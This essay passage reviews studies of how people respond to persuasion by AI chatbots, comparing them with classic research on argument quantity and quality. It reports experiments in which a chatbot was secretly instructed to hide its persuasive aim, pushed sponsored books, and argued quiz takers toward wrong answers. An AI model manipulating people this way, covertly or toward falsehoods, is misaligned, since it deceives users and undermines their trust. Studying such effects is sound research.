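In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read three or nine arguments for a new university exam. When the exam wouldn't affect them, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When it might affect them, nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three, but nine weak ones persuaded them less.

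If listeners respond to AI in the same way, making many claims should work best on people with little reason or ability to examine them. The evidence fits this only loosely. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, but the better-informed people may have already heard the facts. Costello and colleagues found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 9.8 points when people considered the theory very important and by 14.7 when they considered it less important. That difference could be chance. Even if it is real, the large effect on people who care about the subject suggests that the arguments were good as well as numerous.

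Studies have also found that people resist persuasion when they recognise it as a tactic, but results with AI are mixed. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the chatbot's hidden instructions halved its effect. In the conspiracy experiment, a plain warning that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. In the bookshop experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, but this could be due to chance. Perhaps people mind being deceived more than being persuaded, since only the hidden instructions revealed that the chatbot had been told to conceal its aim.

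Listeners don't always react to AI as they do to a person. In a study by Liu and colleagues, quiz takers followed Claude's advice less often after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had remained at least 80% confident in the right one (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (59.1% against 60.0%), although the researchers hadn't told anyone which kind of partner they had. Claude's early advantage may have come from people's trust in its confident, polished messages, which they could lose after one bad argument. Research on listeners is a good source of predictions about AI persuasion, but researchers still need to test those predictions with an AI as the speaker.
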